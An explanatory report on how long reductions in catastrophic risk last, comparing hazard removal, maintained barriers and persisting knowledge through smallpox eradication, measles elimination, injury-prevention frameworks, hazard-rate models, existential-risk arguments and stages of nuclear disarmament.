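# How long reductions in catastrophic risk last: hazard removal, maintained barriers and persisting knowledge in nuclear, biological, climate and AI risk

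## What it means for a risk reduction to last

The durability of a risk reduction is how much of it remains as time passes, and under what conditions. The concept applies to risks from nuclear weapons, epidemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Durability can differ greatly, even between diseases. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries could stop vaccinating against it, and they did so without the disease coming back. *Post-Eradication Operations*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign, reports that 52 of WHO's 156 member states still ran routine vaccination programmes at the end of 1980, two at the end of 1983 and none by the end of 1985.

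The United States still had to vaccinate children against measles after it gained elimination status in 2000, because the virus circulated abroad and travellers kept bringing it in. *Measles Elimination Status* (Michaud, 2026) defines elimination as the absence of very large outbreaks and of any uncontrolled domestic transmission lasting 12 months or more. The country kept this status for 26 years, until an international health body withdrew it in November 2026 (PBS News, *Can the U.S. regain its measles elimination status?*, 2026).

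### Hazards, barriers and knowledge

A hazard is a thing or condition that can cause the harm in question, such as a virus, a warhead, carbon dioxide in the air or a dangerous AI model, even if it is causing no harm now. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) still includes smallpox in its hazard profiles, although the last known natural case was in 1977. This is reasonable because laboratories still hold the virus.

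In this report, a barrier is anything that stands between a hazard and the harm it could cause, including immunity, inspection, law and the safeguards on an AI model. The hazard need not exist yet, so a ban on building something dangerous also counts as a barrier. Barrier maintenance is the continuing work, money or compliance that a barrier needs to keep protecting.

The smallpox campaign achieved hazard removal, a reduction in risk that comes from destroying the hazard or converting it into something harmless. It removed the virus from circulation among people. Measles vaccination in the United States is instead a barrier, because it protects Americans from a virus that is still common in other countries and that travelers can bring in.

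Persisting knowledge, the third notion, differs from the other two because it does not lower risk. It is knowledge of how to make a hazard, which remains after someone has destroyed or blocked the hazard itself. If governments dismantled every nuclear warhead, anyone could still read *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the general account of the atomic bomb project that the US government published in 1945. The book is not a blueprint, and some of what weapon-makers know is tacit knowledge, skill that people pass on through practice and personal contact rather than documents. But a world that had dismantled its warheads would still know more about building them than a world that had never learned how.

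Protective knowledge, by contrast, is lasting know-how that lowers risk, such as how to make a vaccine. Countries kept the ability to vaccinate against smallpox after they stopped doing so. When vaccination ended, WHO's advisers recommended that designated laboratories keep seed lots of vaccinia, the related virus that manufacturers use to make the vaccine.

The three parts of this division come from public health, injury prevention and the sociology of science, where researchers had other aims. No single author proposed the division as a whole.

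### Dowdle's five levels

Public health researchers have thought hardest about when protective work can stop. Walter Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (1998) sets out a five-level scheme of definitions, which a workshop on eradicating infectious diseases had discussed the year before. The definitions were needed because earlier authors had used "eradication" for the extinction of the pathogen, for the absence of a disease even without preventive measures, for an end to transmission within a specified area, and for a worldwide fall to zero that made further control unnecessary. Only some of these states would last after a vaccination programme ended.

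| Level | What people have achieved | Must measures continue? | Dowdle's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease down to a locally acceptable level | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | No cases of the disease in a defined area | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infection | No infections with the agent in a defined area | Yes, to keep transmission from re-establishing itself | Measles, poliomyelitis |
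| Eradication | No infections anywhere in the world, permanently | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent exists neither in nor outside the laboratory | Not specified | None |

The first three levels differ in how much they achieve. A country can reduce neonatal tetanus to zero cases while the bacterium still lives in its soil, and eliminating an infection goes further. But under Dowdle's definitions, all three need continued measures to last, and only eradication removes that need. So although a country with no measles and a world with no smallpox both have zero cases, only the world with no smallpox can end its vaccination programme.

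Dowdle gives no example of extinction. WHO still oversees research with live smallpox virus, so even smallpox, the obvious candidate, does not qualify. The word "permanent" in his definition of eradication is therefore partly a forecast that the virus will stay gone, which depends on nobody releasing it.

Control measures can stop after eradication but not after elimination, because a country that has eliminated a disease at home still needs a barrier while the hazard survives elsewhere. A proposal that never caught on made this condition explicit. In June 1998 a group that included Dowdle met in Atlanta to review the vocabulary. Cochi, de Quadros, Dowdle and colleagues (1998), in *Post-Conference Small Group Report*, suggested dropping "elimination", partly because many languages have a single word for elimination and eradication. They would have spoken instead of eradication within an area,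 where control measures can stop once there is no longer a risk of importing the disease.

Health officials still use the older word, "sustainability", and check for it regularly. The regional commission that reviews measles elimination in the Americas meets every year under a framework for "sustainability and reverification", according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* (2026). The organization's director, Jarbas Barbosa, said that elimination "is not a trophy that is won once", as quoted in Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status* (2026).

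Some upkeep remained even after smallpox was eradicated, so "no measures needed" is best read as "almost none". The commission that certified the eradication thought a return very unlikely, yet it advised WHO to store enough vaccine for 200 million people in case of unforeseen circumstances. By the end of 1985 the reserve could have covered some 300 million. Running the depots cost $21,000 a year and testing the vaccine another $3,000. A few hundred people worldwide, mostly laboratory workers, still had reason to get vaccinated. *Post-Eradication Operations* adds that the reserve made it much easier for governments to end the expensive vaccination of everybody else.

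Many armies went on vaccinating recruits against smallpox after civilian programmes had closed, and some of those recruits infected people at home with the vaccine virus. The WHO chapter finds no scientific reason for the difference and attributes it to political considerations. It does not specify them, but a plausible one is the fear that an enemy had kept the virus. Dowdle's scheme does not cover deliberate reintroduction, because in it a disease returns only when transmission re-establishes itself. Dowdle extends the definitions of control and elimination to noninfectious diseases but no further, so applying his levels to warheads or AI models is an analogy. The analogy is weakest where people might try to rebuild what others have destroyed, so a scheme for catastrophic risk needs a separate entry for knowledge.

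### Haddon's ten strategies

Injury prevention supplies a much fuller inventory of barriers. William Haddon was an American physician who led the federal highway safety agency and later the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In *Energy damage and the Ten Countermeasures Strategies* (1973) he treated injury as a transfer of energy, in amounts or at rates that a body or structure cannot withstand, and listed ten ways to prevent or limit the damage. Seven years later Haddon, in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, widened the list to environmental hazards of every kind, among them weapons, pathogens, oil spills and regimes that wage war. With one of his own examples for each, the wider version runs:

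1. Prevent the creation of the hazard (produce no plutonium).
2. Create less of it (put less lead in paint).
3. Prevent the release of a hazard that exists (pasteurise milk).
4. Change how fast or where it escapes (reactor control rods).
5. Keep hazard and people apart in time or space (evacuation).
6. Put a material barrier between them (surgeon's gloves).
7. Change the hazard's basic qualities (roadside poles that break away).
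8. Make people or things more resistant (immunisation).
9. Begin to counter damage already under way (rescue the shipwrecked).
10. Repair and rehabilitate (rebuild after an earthquake).

Haddon uses the word "barrier" only for the sixth strategy. In the wider sense, the third to sixth and the eighth are also barriers, as is the first when it depends on a rule against creating the hazard. The ninth and tenth apply once harm has started.

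The list has no entry for destroying a hazard that already exists. The seventh strategy comes closest, when the change makes the hazard harmless. Later writers filled this gap, including Jensen (2007), whose *Risk Reduction Strategies* reworked Haddon's list and put first a strategy, "eliminate the hazard", that covers both never creating a hazard and getting rid of one. Combining the two does no harm in workshop design, but it obscures a difference that matters for durability. People who have made a hazard and then destroyed it usually know how to make it again, whereas people who never made it may not.

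The abstract of the 1973 paper describes the ten strategies as standing in logical sequence, not in order of preference, and in 1980 Haddon warned that the list gives no formula for action in particular cases. He did prefer "passive" measures, which protect people who do nothing, to "active" ones, which need their cooperation. Baker and Haddon's *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (1974) compares purifying the public water supply with requiring people to boil their own, and airbags with seat belts, which occupants must fasten on every trip. American carmakers had just fitted 1974 models with a lock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had dealt with their belts. Even so, early results showed only about half the drivers of those cars wearing belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the lock.

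Protections that people must renew every day have more chances to lapse than passive ones, but a protection that is passive for its users may still depend on upkeep by someone else. People who drink from a water supply don't have to maintain it, but somebody has to run the waterworks. Moving the upkeep from millions of households to a few employees and a budget is usually an improvement, though it also means that one bad decision can end the protection for everyone at once.

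### The hierarchy of controls

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the standard American ranking of workplace safety measures, the *Hierarchy of Controls*, which ranks five kinds of action by "general effectiveness". Elimination comes first, such as changing a process so it no longer uses a toxic chemical. Substitution swaps in something safer, such as plant-based printing ink instead of solvent-based ink. Engineering controls, such as ventilation, keep the hazard away from the worker. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation or rest breaks. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, comes last.

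Effectiveness and durability overlap in the hierarchy, but a more effective measure does not always last longer. CDC explains that the top three levels work better because they need little human interaction, and that the bottom two demand "significant and ongoing effort" from workers and supervisors. A factory that stops using a toxic solvent has taken the most effective step available, but a new manager can reverse it with one purchase order. A thick concrete wall around a noisy machine is two levels lower but may still be standing after the company has closed.

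The hierarchy has critics even as a ranking by effectiveness. Jensen, in *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, objects that its compilers sorted measures into categories and then assumed that the categories ran from most to least effective. Jensen would keep three broad priorities (eliminate the hazard, use engineering, use administrative methods) and rank nothing within them. In a noisy room, for example, a warning sign, training, ear protection and enforced rules each have little effect alone but a substantial effect when combined. Jensen's 2007 paper also lists "compromised hazard controls" as a source of hazard, such as an extension cord with damaged insulation or a machine whose safety device no longer works. This bears on upkeep because a neglected barrier can be worse than none if people still trust it.

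### Four questions to ask of any reduction

Because none of these schemes measures durability directly, it helps to put the same four questions to every case.

Measures that reduce a risk often destroy none of the hazard. Vaccinating American children, for example, does not remove the measles virus from other countries. When a measure does destroy some of the hazard, whether the reduction lasts depends partly on how much is left and where, since a remnant in a freezer or a neighbouring country's arsenal may be enough for the hazard to return.

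To judge whether a risk reduction will last, we need to know what upkeep it requires, who does the work, who pays for it, and how soon the protection fails if they stop. Barriers fade at very different speeds. Inspection ends the day the inspectors leave. If a population stops vaccinating against measles, its immune adults stay immune for decades, but each year's births add people who are not immune, so a lapse can go on for some time before it causes harm.

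How long a risk reduction lasts depends partly on what knowledge remains. It matters whether the know-how is held in published documents, in restricted files or by a few ageing specialists, and whether protective knowledge has survived along with dangerous knowledge.

Reconstitution time is how long it would take to remake a removed hazard after a decision to do so. It depends on materials, equipment and skilled people as well as on knowledge. Even when the knowledge is public, a long reconstitution time is valuable because it gives other people time to notice and respond. Better tools can shorten it even if the original measure stays unchanged. The concept hardly applies to hazards such as measles, which still exist but are held back by a barrier. For these, the relevant interval is how long the protection lasts after its upkeep stops.

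### Size, certainty and legal permanence

Three other properties of a risk reduction are easy to confuse with durability. One is size, meaning how far the risk falls while the measure works. Jensen's examples of eliminating a hazard include replacing a raised floor mat with one set flush into the floor, so that people don't trip on its edges. The reduction in risk is tiny but will last as long as the floor. A vaccination campaign can save many lives in a year and still need repeating for every new generation.

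How certain a risk reduction is and how long it lasts are separate matters. Jensen notes that removing an existing hazard may be a permanent and completely reliable fix, or may work only nearly all of the time. A barrier can be close to perfect today and gone next year. People can also be unsure whether a reduction is permanent when it is, which was roughly the smallpox commission's position when it asked for a vaccine reserve.

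The last is legal permanence. A statute or treaty with no expiry date protects people only as long as they obey it and legislators don't repeal or weaken it. *Identifying and Choosing Prevention Strategies*, an injury-prevention course text, describes what happened to American motorcycle helmet laws. The laws worked, but once states could repeal them without losing funding, a majority repealed or seriously weakened theirs, and motorcyclists' death rates went back up. Official certification can also outlast the achievement it certifies. Elimination ends once measles has spread within a country for 12 months without interruption. PAHO withdrew the United States' status some time after the virus had passed that mark, so for a while the country was still certified even though elimination had ended.

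## Calculating how much a lasting reduction is worth

A hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. In "hazard removal", by contrast, "hazard" means a dangerous thing. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe within that period is P = 1 − exp(−H).

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard rate of 1% a month for a year, which produces a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. The probability is below 12% because a first catastrophe in March rules out a first catastrophe in June. The gap grows with H, so an H of 1.386 corresponds to a probability of 75%, and halving it lowers the probability only to 50%.

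### Four ways to halve a hazard rate

In a hypothetical example, a catastrophe has a hazard rate of 1% a year, so over 50 years H is 0.5 and P is 39.3%. Half of the hazard rate comes from a single stockpile, which people can deal with in one of four ways. Each cuts the hazard rate to 0.5% a year on the first day.

**Permanent removal.** They destroy the stockpile and nobody ever rebuilds it. H is 0.005 × 50 = 0.25, so P is 22.1%.

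**A fading barrier.** The barrier's effect shrinks at a continuous rate of 5% a year, so after t years it lowers the hazard rate by 0.005 × exp(−0.05t). Over 50 years, those reductions add up to 0.005 × (1 − exp(−2.5)) / 0.05, or 0.092. H is therefore 0.5 − 0.092 = 0.408, and P is 33.5%.

**A repaired barrier** works either fully or not at all. While working, it fails at a rate of 0.05 a year, or once in 20 years on average. Crews restore it at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the average repair takes two years. In the long run it is out of action for 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) of the time, about 9%. Because it starts in working order, it is expected to be out of action for slightly less than that share of 50 years, or 4.4 years. Each of those years adds 0.005 to H, bringing H to 0.272 and P to about 23.8%.

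**Removal and remaking.** They destroy the stockpile, but someone may decide to rebuild it, at a rate of 0.02 a year, and rebuilding takes five years. The probability that the stockpile is back by year t is zero for the first five years and 1 − exp(−0.02(t − 5)) after that. Over 50 years, the expected time with the stockpile back is 15.3 years. H is 0.25 + 0.077 = 0.327, and P is about 27.9%.

| Measure | H over 50 years | P over 50 years | P over 200 years |
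|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 39.3% | 86.5% |
| Permanent removal | 0.250 | 22.1% | 63.2% |
| Repaired barrier | 0.272 | 23.8% | 66.4% |
| Removal and remaking | 0.327 | 27.9% | 82.3% |
| Fading barrier | 0.408 | 33.5% | 85.0% |

The figures for the repaired barrier and for remaking slightly overstate P, because H depends on chance in both cases and the calculation uses its expected value. Averaging P over all possible histories leaves the repaired barrier's figure at 23.8% and lowers the 50-year figure for remaking to 27.6%.

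A barrier that people reliably repair can thus nearly match permanent removal, and it does better than a removal that others may undo. Almost all of its advantage comes from the repairs, because without them its expected effect would shrink by 5% a year, as the fading barrier's does, and P would again be 33.5%. If repairs took 20 years on average instead of two, P would be about 29.5%.

The gaps widen over longer periods. The fading barrier reduces H by at most 0.1, the equivalent of 20 years at full strength, so after two centuries it has made hardly any difference. Removal and remaking ends up nearly as badly, because by then someone has probably rebuilt the stockpile. Lengthening the reconstitution time from five years to 20 lowers the 50-year figure from 27.9% to 25.0%. This probably understates the benefit, since the calculation leaves out anything that other people might do with the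 warning.

The example makes the repaired barrier look better by treating failures as independent of everything else. A war or a financial collapse could break a barrier, scatter the people who repair it and raise the hazard rate in the same year.

### When the barrier holds and the hazard rate grows

A barrier can also cover a shrinking share of a hazard even if it works as well as it did on the first day. For example, an inspectorate with enough staff for 50 plants covers half of them in a country that has 100. If the number of plants grows at a continuous 10% a year, there will be 272 after ten years, and the same staff will cover 18% of them.

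The arithmetic is the same for a hazard rate. If the rate grows at 10% a year, a fixed gain that removed half of it at the start removes 0.5 × exp(−1), or about 18%, after ten years. The fading barrier in the previous example, facing a constant hazard rate, still removes 30% after the same period. The falling percentages alone do not show whether a barrier is wearing out. Repair would restore the fading barrier but would not help the inspectorate, which needs 10% more inspectors every year to keep removing the same share of the hazard.

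Some protections automatically remove more risk as the hazard rate rises. For example, a safer standard design that halves the danger from each plant halves the total danger however many plants there are. Gan treats safety knowledge in AI development the same way, as a stock that proportionally reduces the hazard rate of every later model, and notes that the results depend heavily on the knowledge carrying over.

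### What one safer century is worth

So far the calculation has included the number of catastrophes but not what they would destroy. For existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or an equally permanent loss, most of what is at stake may lie in later centuries. The value of a reduction that lasts one century then depends on the dangers that come afterwards, because they could destroy what the reduction saved.

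In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates the expected value of the future with a simple model that Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised. He assumes that every century people live through has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has value. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v if r is 20% and 999v if r is 0.1%.

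Suppose someone cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves the risk in each later century at r. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all later ones, or v/r in total, so the reduction is worth f × r × v/r = f × v. This does not depend on r, so halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, and eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth v, the value of one century.

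If the same cut applies in every century, its value is (v/r) × f/(1 − f). With r = 0.2 and f = 0.5, the value of the future rises from 4v to 9v, a gain of 5v. A cut that lasts one century gains 0.5v, so making it permanent multiplies its value by ten. The general multiplier is 1/(r(1 − f)), or one divided by the remaining risk per century. If the risk is 0.2% a century, making a halving permanent multiplies its value by a thousand. Durability adds the most value when the remaining risk is low, because people are then more likely to survive to benefit from the cut in later centuries.

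Thorstad uses this result to challenge the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically important. Supporters of the claim often cite high estimates of the risk, but in this model a high risk limits the value of even a permanent cut. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by 90% in every century is worth 45v. Thorstad also doubts that anyone could achieve such a cut, because the institutions responsible, or their successors, would have to last for millions of years.

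In practice, the range that matters lies between one century and for ever. The research group Rethink Priorities rebuilt the model with time measured in years and made the duration of a reduction, which it calls persistence, a variable. It gives two examples: a law restricting AI computing power that the next government is likely to overturn after five years, and a shield in space that could protect the Earth from asteroids for thousands of years. Persistence has diminishing returns. An extra year adds more to a measure that lasts one year than to one that lasts a hundred, because humanity may not survive to benefit from the hundred-and-first.

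The group also hypothesizes, without data, that persistence above 50 years is unlikely, because actions that cut risk both drastically and for a long time are rare. The eradication of smallpox, now 46 years old, will probably be an exception. Another reason to be cautious about assuming long persistence is that someone else might have taken the same action later. If another country would have destroyed the stockpile ten years from now, destroying it today adds only ten years of safety, even though the stockpile never comes back.

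### The time of perils

The usual reply to Thorstad's argument is that risk will not stay constant. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which people often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. If so, a temporary reduction in risk can have a permanent benefit, because it only has to last until that period ends.

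Thorstad agrees that this would change the result and calculates by how much. Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, with a risk of r in each, and let V be the value of the safe future that follows. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V. The first term cannot exceed v, but the second can be enormous if N is small and the later risk is low enough to make V large.

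The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk when r is 20%. With constant risk, the same cut would be worth 0.1v.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

A short-lived measure is therefore valuable only if the perilous period is also short and the risk afterwards is close to zero. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect this and finds none of them good enough.

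One argument for the hypothesis is that humanity will grow wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Thorstad replies that the expected gains are too small. For example, if countries learned to act as one, they would care about everyone's safety, but many people already live in countries with at least 5% of the world's population. Acting as one would multiply what such a country has at stake by at most 20, and the hypothesis requires a far larger gain.

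Settling space would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes together at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. An engineered pandemic or a hostile AI could probably reach a settlement on Mars too.

Thorstad takes the economic reason most seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that existential risk may follow a Kuznets curve, rising as societies get rich and falling once they are rich enough to pay for safety. But in his model the danger comes from consumption, while most people who worry about existential risk blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although countries have an incentive to leave the expense to each other. Some safety research also creates new dangers, since a technology that can push asteroids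 away from the Earth can also push them towards it.

Thorstad leaves out a fourth reason, that advanced AI might end the time of perils by managing the other risks, and says in a footnote that it would need more space than a paper allows. Readers discussed this reason after Harris (2023), in *Summary*, outlined *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument. Larks objected to the omission, saying this is the main reason most people believe the time of perils hypothesis. Wei Dai argued that a civilisation near the limits of technology could defend itself against every known danger without fearing new inventions. titotal thought that AI might reduce other risks but called it wishful thinking to expect nearly zero risk for the rest of time.

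Present evidence can't settle this, but the hypothesis can matter even if we aren't confident in it. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that the sceptical result requires near-certainty that long-run risk will never get close to zero. On the table's figures, a one-in-ten chance of the 160v case contributes 16v, many times the 0.1v from constant risk. The conclusion then depends on the probability we give the best scenario, and we have little to base that probability on.

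A reader of the Rethink Priorities report added that estimates of extinction risk should fall the longer humanity survives, even if nothing improves. Suppose that the risk per century is constant but unknown, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The chance of extinction in the first century is then 1/2. Surviving that century makes very high values less likely, so the chance in the second is 1/3, and the chance in the nth, for those who reach it, is 1/(n + 1). This starting assumption is extreme, but any serious uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect.

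### State risk and step risk

How long a reduction has to last also depends on how the risk arises. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks, which Ord and others call transition risks. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk accumulates for as long as people remain in a given condition. For example, an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from passing into a new condition and generally doesn't depend on how long the passage takes. The entry suggests AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

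A barrier against a state risk has to hold for as long as the state lasts, so all the calculations about fading and repair apply, whereas a barrier against a step risk has to hold only during the passage. If the passage came ten years from now, the fading barrier from the invented example would still have 61% of its strength, and what happened to it afterwards would not matter. A measure that lasts a month could reduce a step risk as much as a permanent one if the passage falls within that month.

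Many dangers involve both state risk and step risk, and then timing involves a trade-off. Gan observes that a pause in development stops the step risk while it lasts, but the state risk from existing systems keeps accumulating. If developers only slow down, they face the same total step risk and spend longer exposed to the state risk.

### How growth changes the total

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner model both kinds of risk. They start with state risk and let the hazard rate depend only on the level of technology. A civilisation that moves through a range of technologies twice as fast spends half as long at each level, so it faces half the cumulative hazard. If it stops for good at any level where the hazard rate is above zero, the cumulative hazard H grows without limit and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. In this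 model, faster progress can therefore make long-run survival more likely but can't make it less likely.

Nothing in the model implies that later technology will be safer, so the economists add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. Better technology always raises the hazard rate unless the planner acts. While people are poor, the planner gives up nothing. As they get richer, extra consumption becomes less valuable and the future becomes more valuable, so the planner starts to give up consumption for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, following a Kuznets curve. Long-run survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. In an illustrative simulation with a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year today, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises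 that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Safety in this model is a barrier that needs constant maintenance. The hazard rate falls only because the planner gives up a growing share of what people could consume. With the simulation's settings, productive capacity grows by 2% a year forever, while consumption growth slows towards 0.8%. If a later planner stopped making this sacrifice, the hazard rate would jump higher than ever before, because the technology would still exist.

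For step risk, the effect of faster progress depends on whether running dangerous experiments at the same time changes how dangerous each one is. If each carries a fixed risk, speed doesn't change the total risk. Faster progress raises the total if running many at once makes each more dangerous, and lowers it if running many at once makes each less dangerous. The planner's response can shift these conditions, sometimes enough that faster progress reduces the total where it otherwise would not.

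A revised version from December 2025 combined the two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate which minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), step risk can limit this rate, but the rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. It may still be lower than today's rate, so the blog goes too far in concluding that a pause merely lengthens exposure. The 2024 paper also considers growth in all technologies together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner note there that holding back dangerous technologies while encouraging protective ones may well work better than changing the speed of everything.

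They also believe that their new model withstands Thorstad's criticism of Aschenbrenner's earlier one. The complaint about consumption no longer applies, because technology drives the danger directly in the new model. But the model still assumes that the planner chooses the best policy, and they acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse the result.

### Paying once or paying for ever

Removing a hazard usually takes one large payment, while maintaining a barrier takes a smaller one every year. To compare them, economists convert the yearly payments into a present value, the sum that would cover them all if invested today. If the payment is c a year forever and the interest rate is i, the present value is c/i. WHO's smallpox vaccine reserve cost $24,000 a year for storage and testing, so a fund of $800,000 earning 3% a year could have covered those costs indefinitely.

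Suppose destroying the stockpile in the invented example costs $1 billion and maintaining a barrier around it costs $40 million a year. At 5% interest, the barrier's cost has a present value of $800 million, so the barrier is cheaper. At 2%, the present value is $2 billion, so removal is cheaper. The two options cost the same at 4%. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about which option is cheaper if the interest rates they use differ by a few percentage points.

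Upkeep that grows is much more expensive. If the yearly payment c rises at a rate g, the present value at interest rate i is c/(i − g), so the same barrier costs $1.33 billion at 5% interest if its upkeep rises by 2% a year. If upkeep grows at or above the interest rate, no finite sum is enough. This applies to the inspectorate that needs 10% more staff every year, for as long as the number of plants keeps growing.

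Removal may also have to be paid for more than once. If people rebuild the stockpile at the rate assumed earlier, and destroying it costs $1 billion each time, the expected cost at a 5% discount rate is about $1.29 billion.

We can discount upkeep in this way without caring less about people in the future, because money set aside now earns interest and can pay for more upkeep later. A death 50 years from now is as bad as one today, though whether to discount the harm as well is a separate and much more contested question.

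The present-value calculation also assumes that someone will keep paying for the barrier. At 5% interest, removal costs $200 million more than the barrier. If crews would repair the barrier within two years on average, choosing removal lowers the probability of catastrophe over 50 years by 1.7 percentage points, from 23.8% to 22.1%. If budget cuts would stretch the average repair time to 20 years, choosing removal lowers the probability by 7.4 points.

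## Destroying a hazard: viruses, warheads and chemical weapons

In the strict sense, a hazard is removed when a particular stock of vials, warheads or shells no longer exists in usable form and nobody has to take further action against that stock to stay safe. Others of the same kind may survive elsewhere. A locked store does not meet this definition because someone has to keep guarding it, and neither does a dismantled weapon whose parts can be reassembled.

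### Smallpox after eradication

Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, infects only humans, so once the last patients had recovered or died, it had no animal population to return from. The circulating virus therefore passes the strict test. Eradication cost under $2 billion in today's money, according to Works in Progress' *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars*. The United States alone had been spending about half that every year on routine vaccination and on keeping the disease out.

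Laboratories still had the smallpox virus. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2022) counts 75 that stored it in 1975 and two in 1984. The last natural infection was in 1977, and the last known human case came a year later from a laboratory accident in Britain. The two authorized repositories today are the CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk.

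This arrangement was meant to be temporary. In 1986 a WHO committee concluded that live virus was no longer needed, because cloned fragments of its DNA would be enough to answer future diagnostic questions. One member had consulted some 60 virologists in 21 countries, and only five wanted to keep the virus indefinitely. In 1990 the committee called for destruction by the end of 1993, but in 1994 it postponed the date. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, then chose 30 June 1999, but as that date approached it authorized "temporary" retention for research. In 2011 it reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but set no date, and in 2024 it endorsed keeping them, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research*. The next review is due by 2029.

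The main argument for keeping the virus is that researchers need it to develop drugs. American regulators approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in 2018. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), most of WHO's advisers then wanted live virus to develop a second drug that works differently. They saw no need for it in new vaccine studies and disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it. The case for a second drug has since strengthened, because a few mpox patients on long courses of tecovirimat have developed resistant infections. But this kind of research has no clear end point, and the temporary retention has now lasted 27 years.

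Variola virus also turned out to exist outside the two repositories. In June 2014 workers at the US National Institutes of Health found 16 old vials that carried variola labels or looked as if they might contain the virus. Tests found variola DNA and viable virus in six of them. According to Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, the vials had been in storage for more than 60 years, so they were left out of the consolidation of the 1970s and 1980s even though the United States was helping to run it. Staff later destroyed the six vials in front of WHO observers, but nobody knows how many similar ones remain in other freezers.

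The authorized stocks need continuing oversight, and WHO has a mandate to inspect each repository every two years. At its latest visit to Atlanta, in April and May 2026, inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction, though WHO (2026) asked for a plan for further improvements. The schedule has slipped before. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. Inspectors usually come during a laboratory's annual maintenance shutdown, when they can enter areas that are hard to access while staff are handling live virus.

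WHO's smallpox vaccine reserve has shrunk since 1985, when it could have covered some 300 million people. By 2024 it consisted of 2.7 million doses in Switzerland and about 28 million promised by governments, including 20 million from the United States, according to Public Citizen's *Smallpox Vaccine Commitment Tracker* (2022, since updated). The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) concludes that this would probably be too little for a global response. WHO's advisers had earlier been less concerned, because countries held an estimated 600 to 700 million doses in all and manufacturers could make more, but the existing doses would help the world only if those countries shared them.

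Removing the circulating virus also made any surviving virus more dangerous. Most people alive today have never been vaccinated against smallpox, and it is unclear how well protection has lasted in those who have. The National Academies cite a study suggesting that about 15% of Americans should not receive the older vaccines, which contain a virus that can multiply in the body. The share rises to about 38% if people who live with them also have to avoid these vaccines. Newer vaccines avoid the problem but make up a small part of WHO's reserve.

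When countries stop maintaining a barrier because its main target is gone, they may also lose protection against other hazards. Smallpox vaccination, for example, also protected people against mpox, a milder disease caused by a related virus. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov report that by 2010, thirty years after vaccination stopped, the incidence of human mpox in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had risen twentyfold. WHO counted 124,753 confirmed cases and 272 deaths in 128 countries between 2022 and 2024. Some scientists think that waning immunity contributed to the rise, although better surveillance and changes in the virus may also have contributed.

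### Degrees of nuclear disarmament

A country giving up nuclear weapons can stop at several stages between a warhead on a missile and no warhead at all. The stages differ mainly in reconstitution time. The table gives rough estimates of these times for a country that still has its weapons plants.

| What people do | What they still have | What it takes to reverse | Reconstitution time |
|---|---|---|---|
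| Take the warhead off deployment | A complete warhead in storage | Transport and loading | Days or weeks for bombers, months or longer for missiles |
| Dismantle it and store the core | The hardest parts to make | Reassembly, with some new components | Months to years |
| Dilute its uranium into reactor fuel | Low-enriched uranium | Enrichment, new metal parts and assembly | Probably years for an arsenal |
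| Burn the fuel in a reactor | Radioactive spent fuel | Fresh uranium, then all of the above | Longer still |

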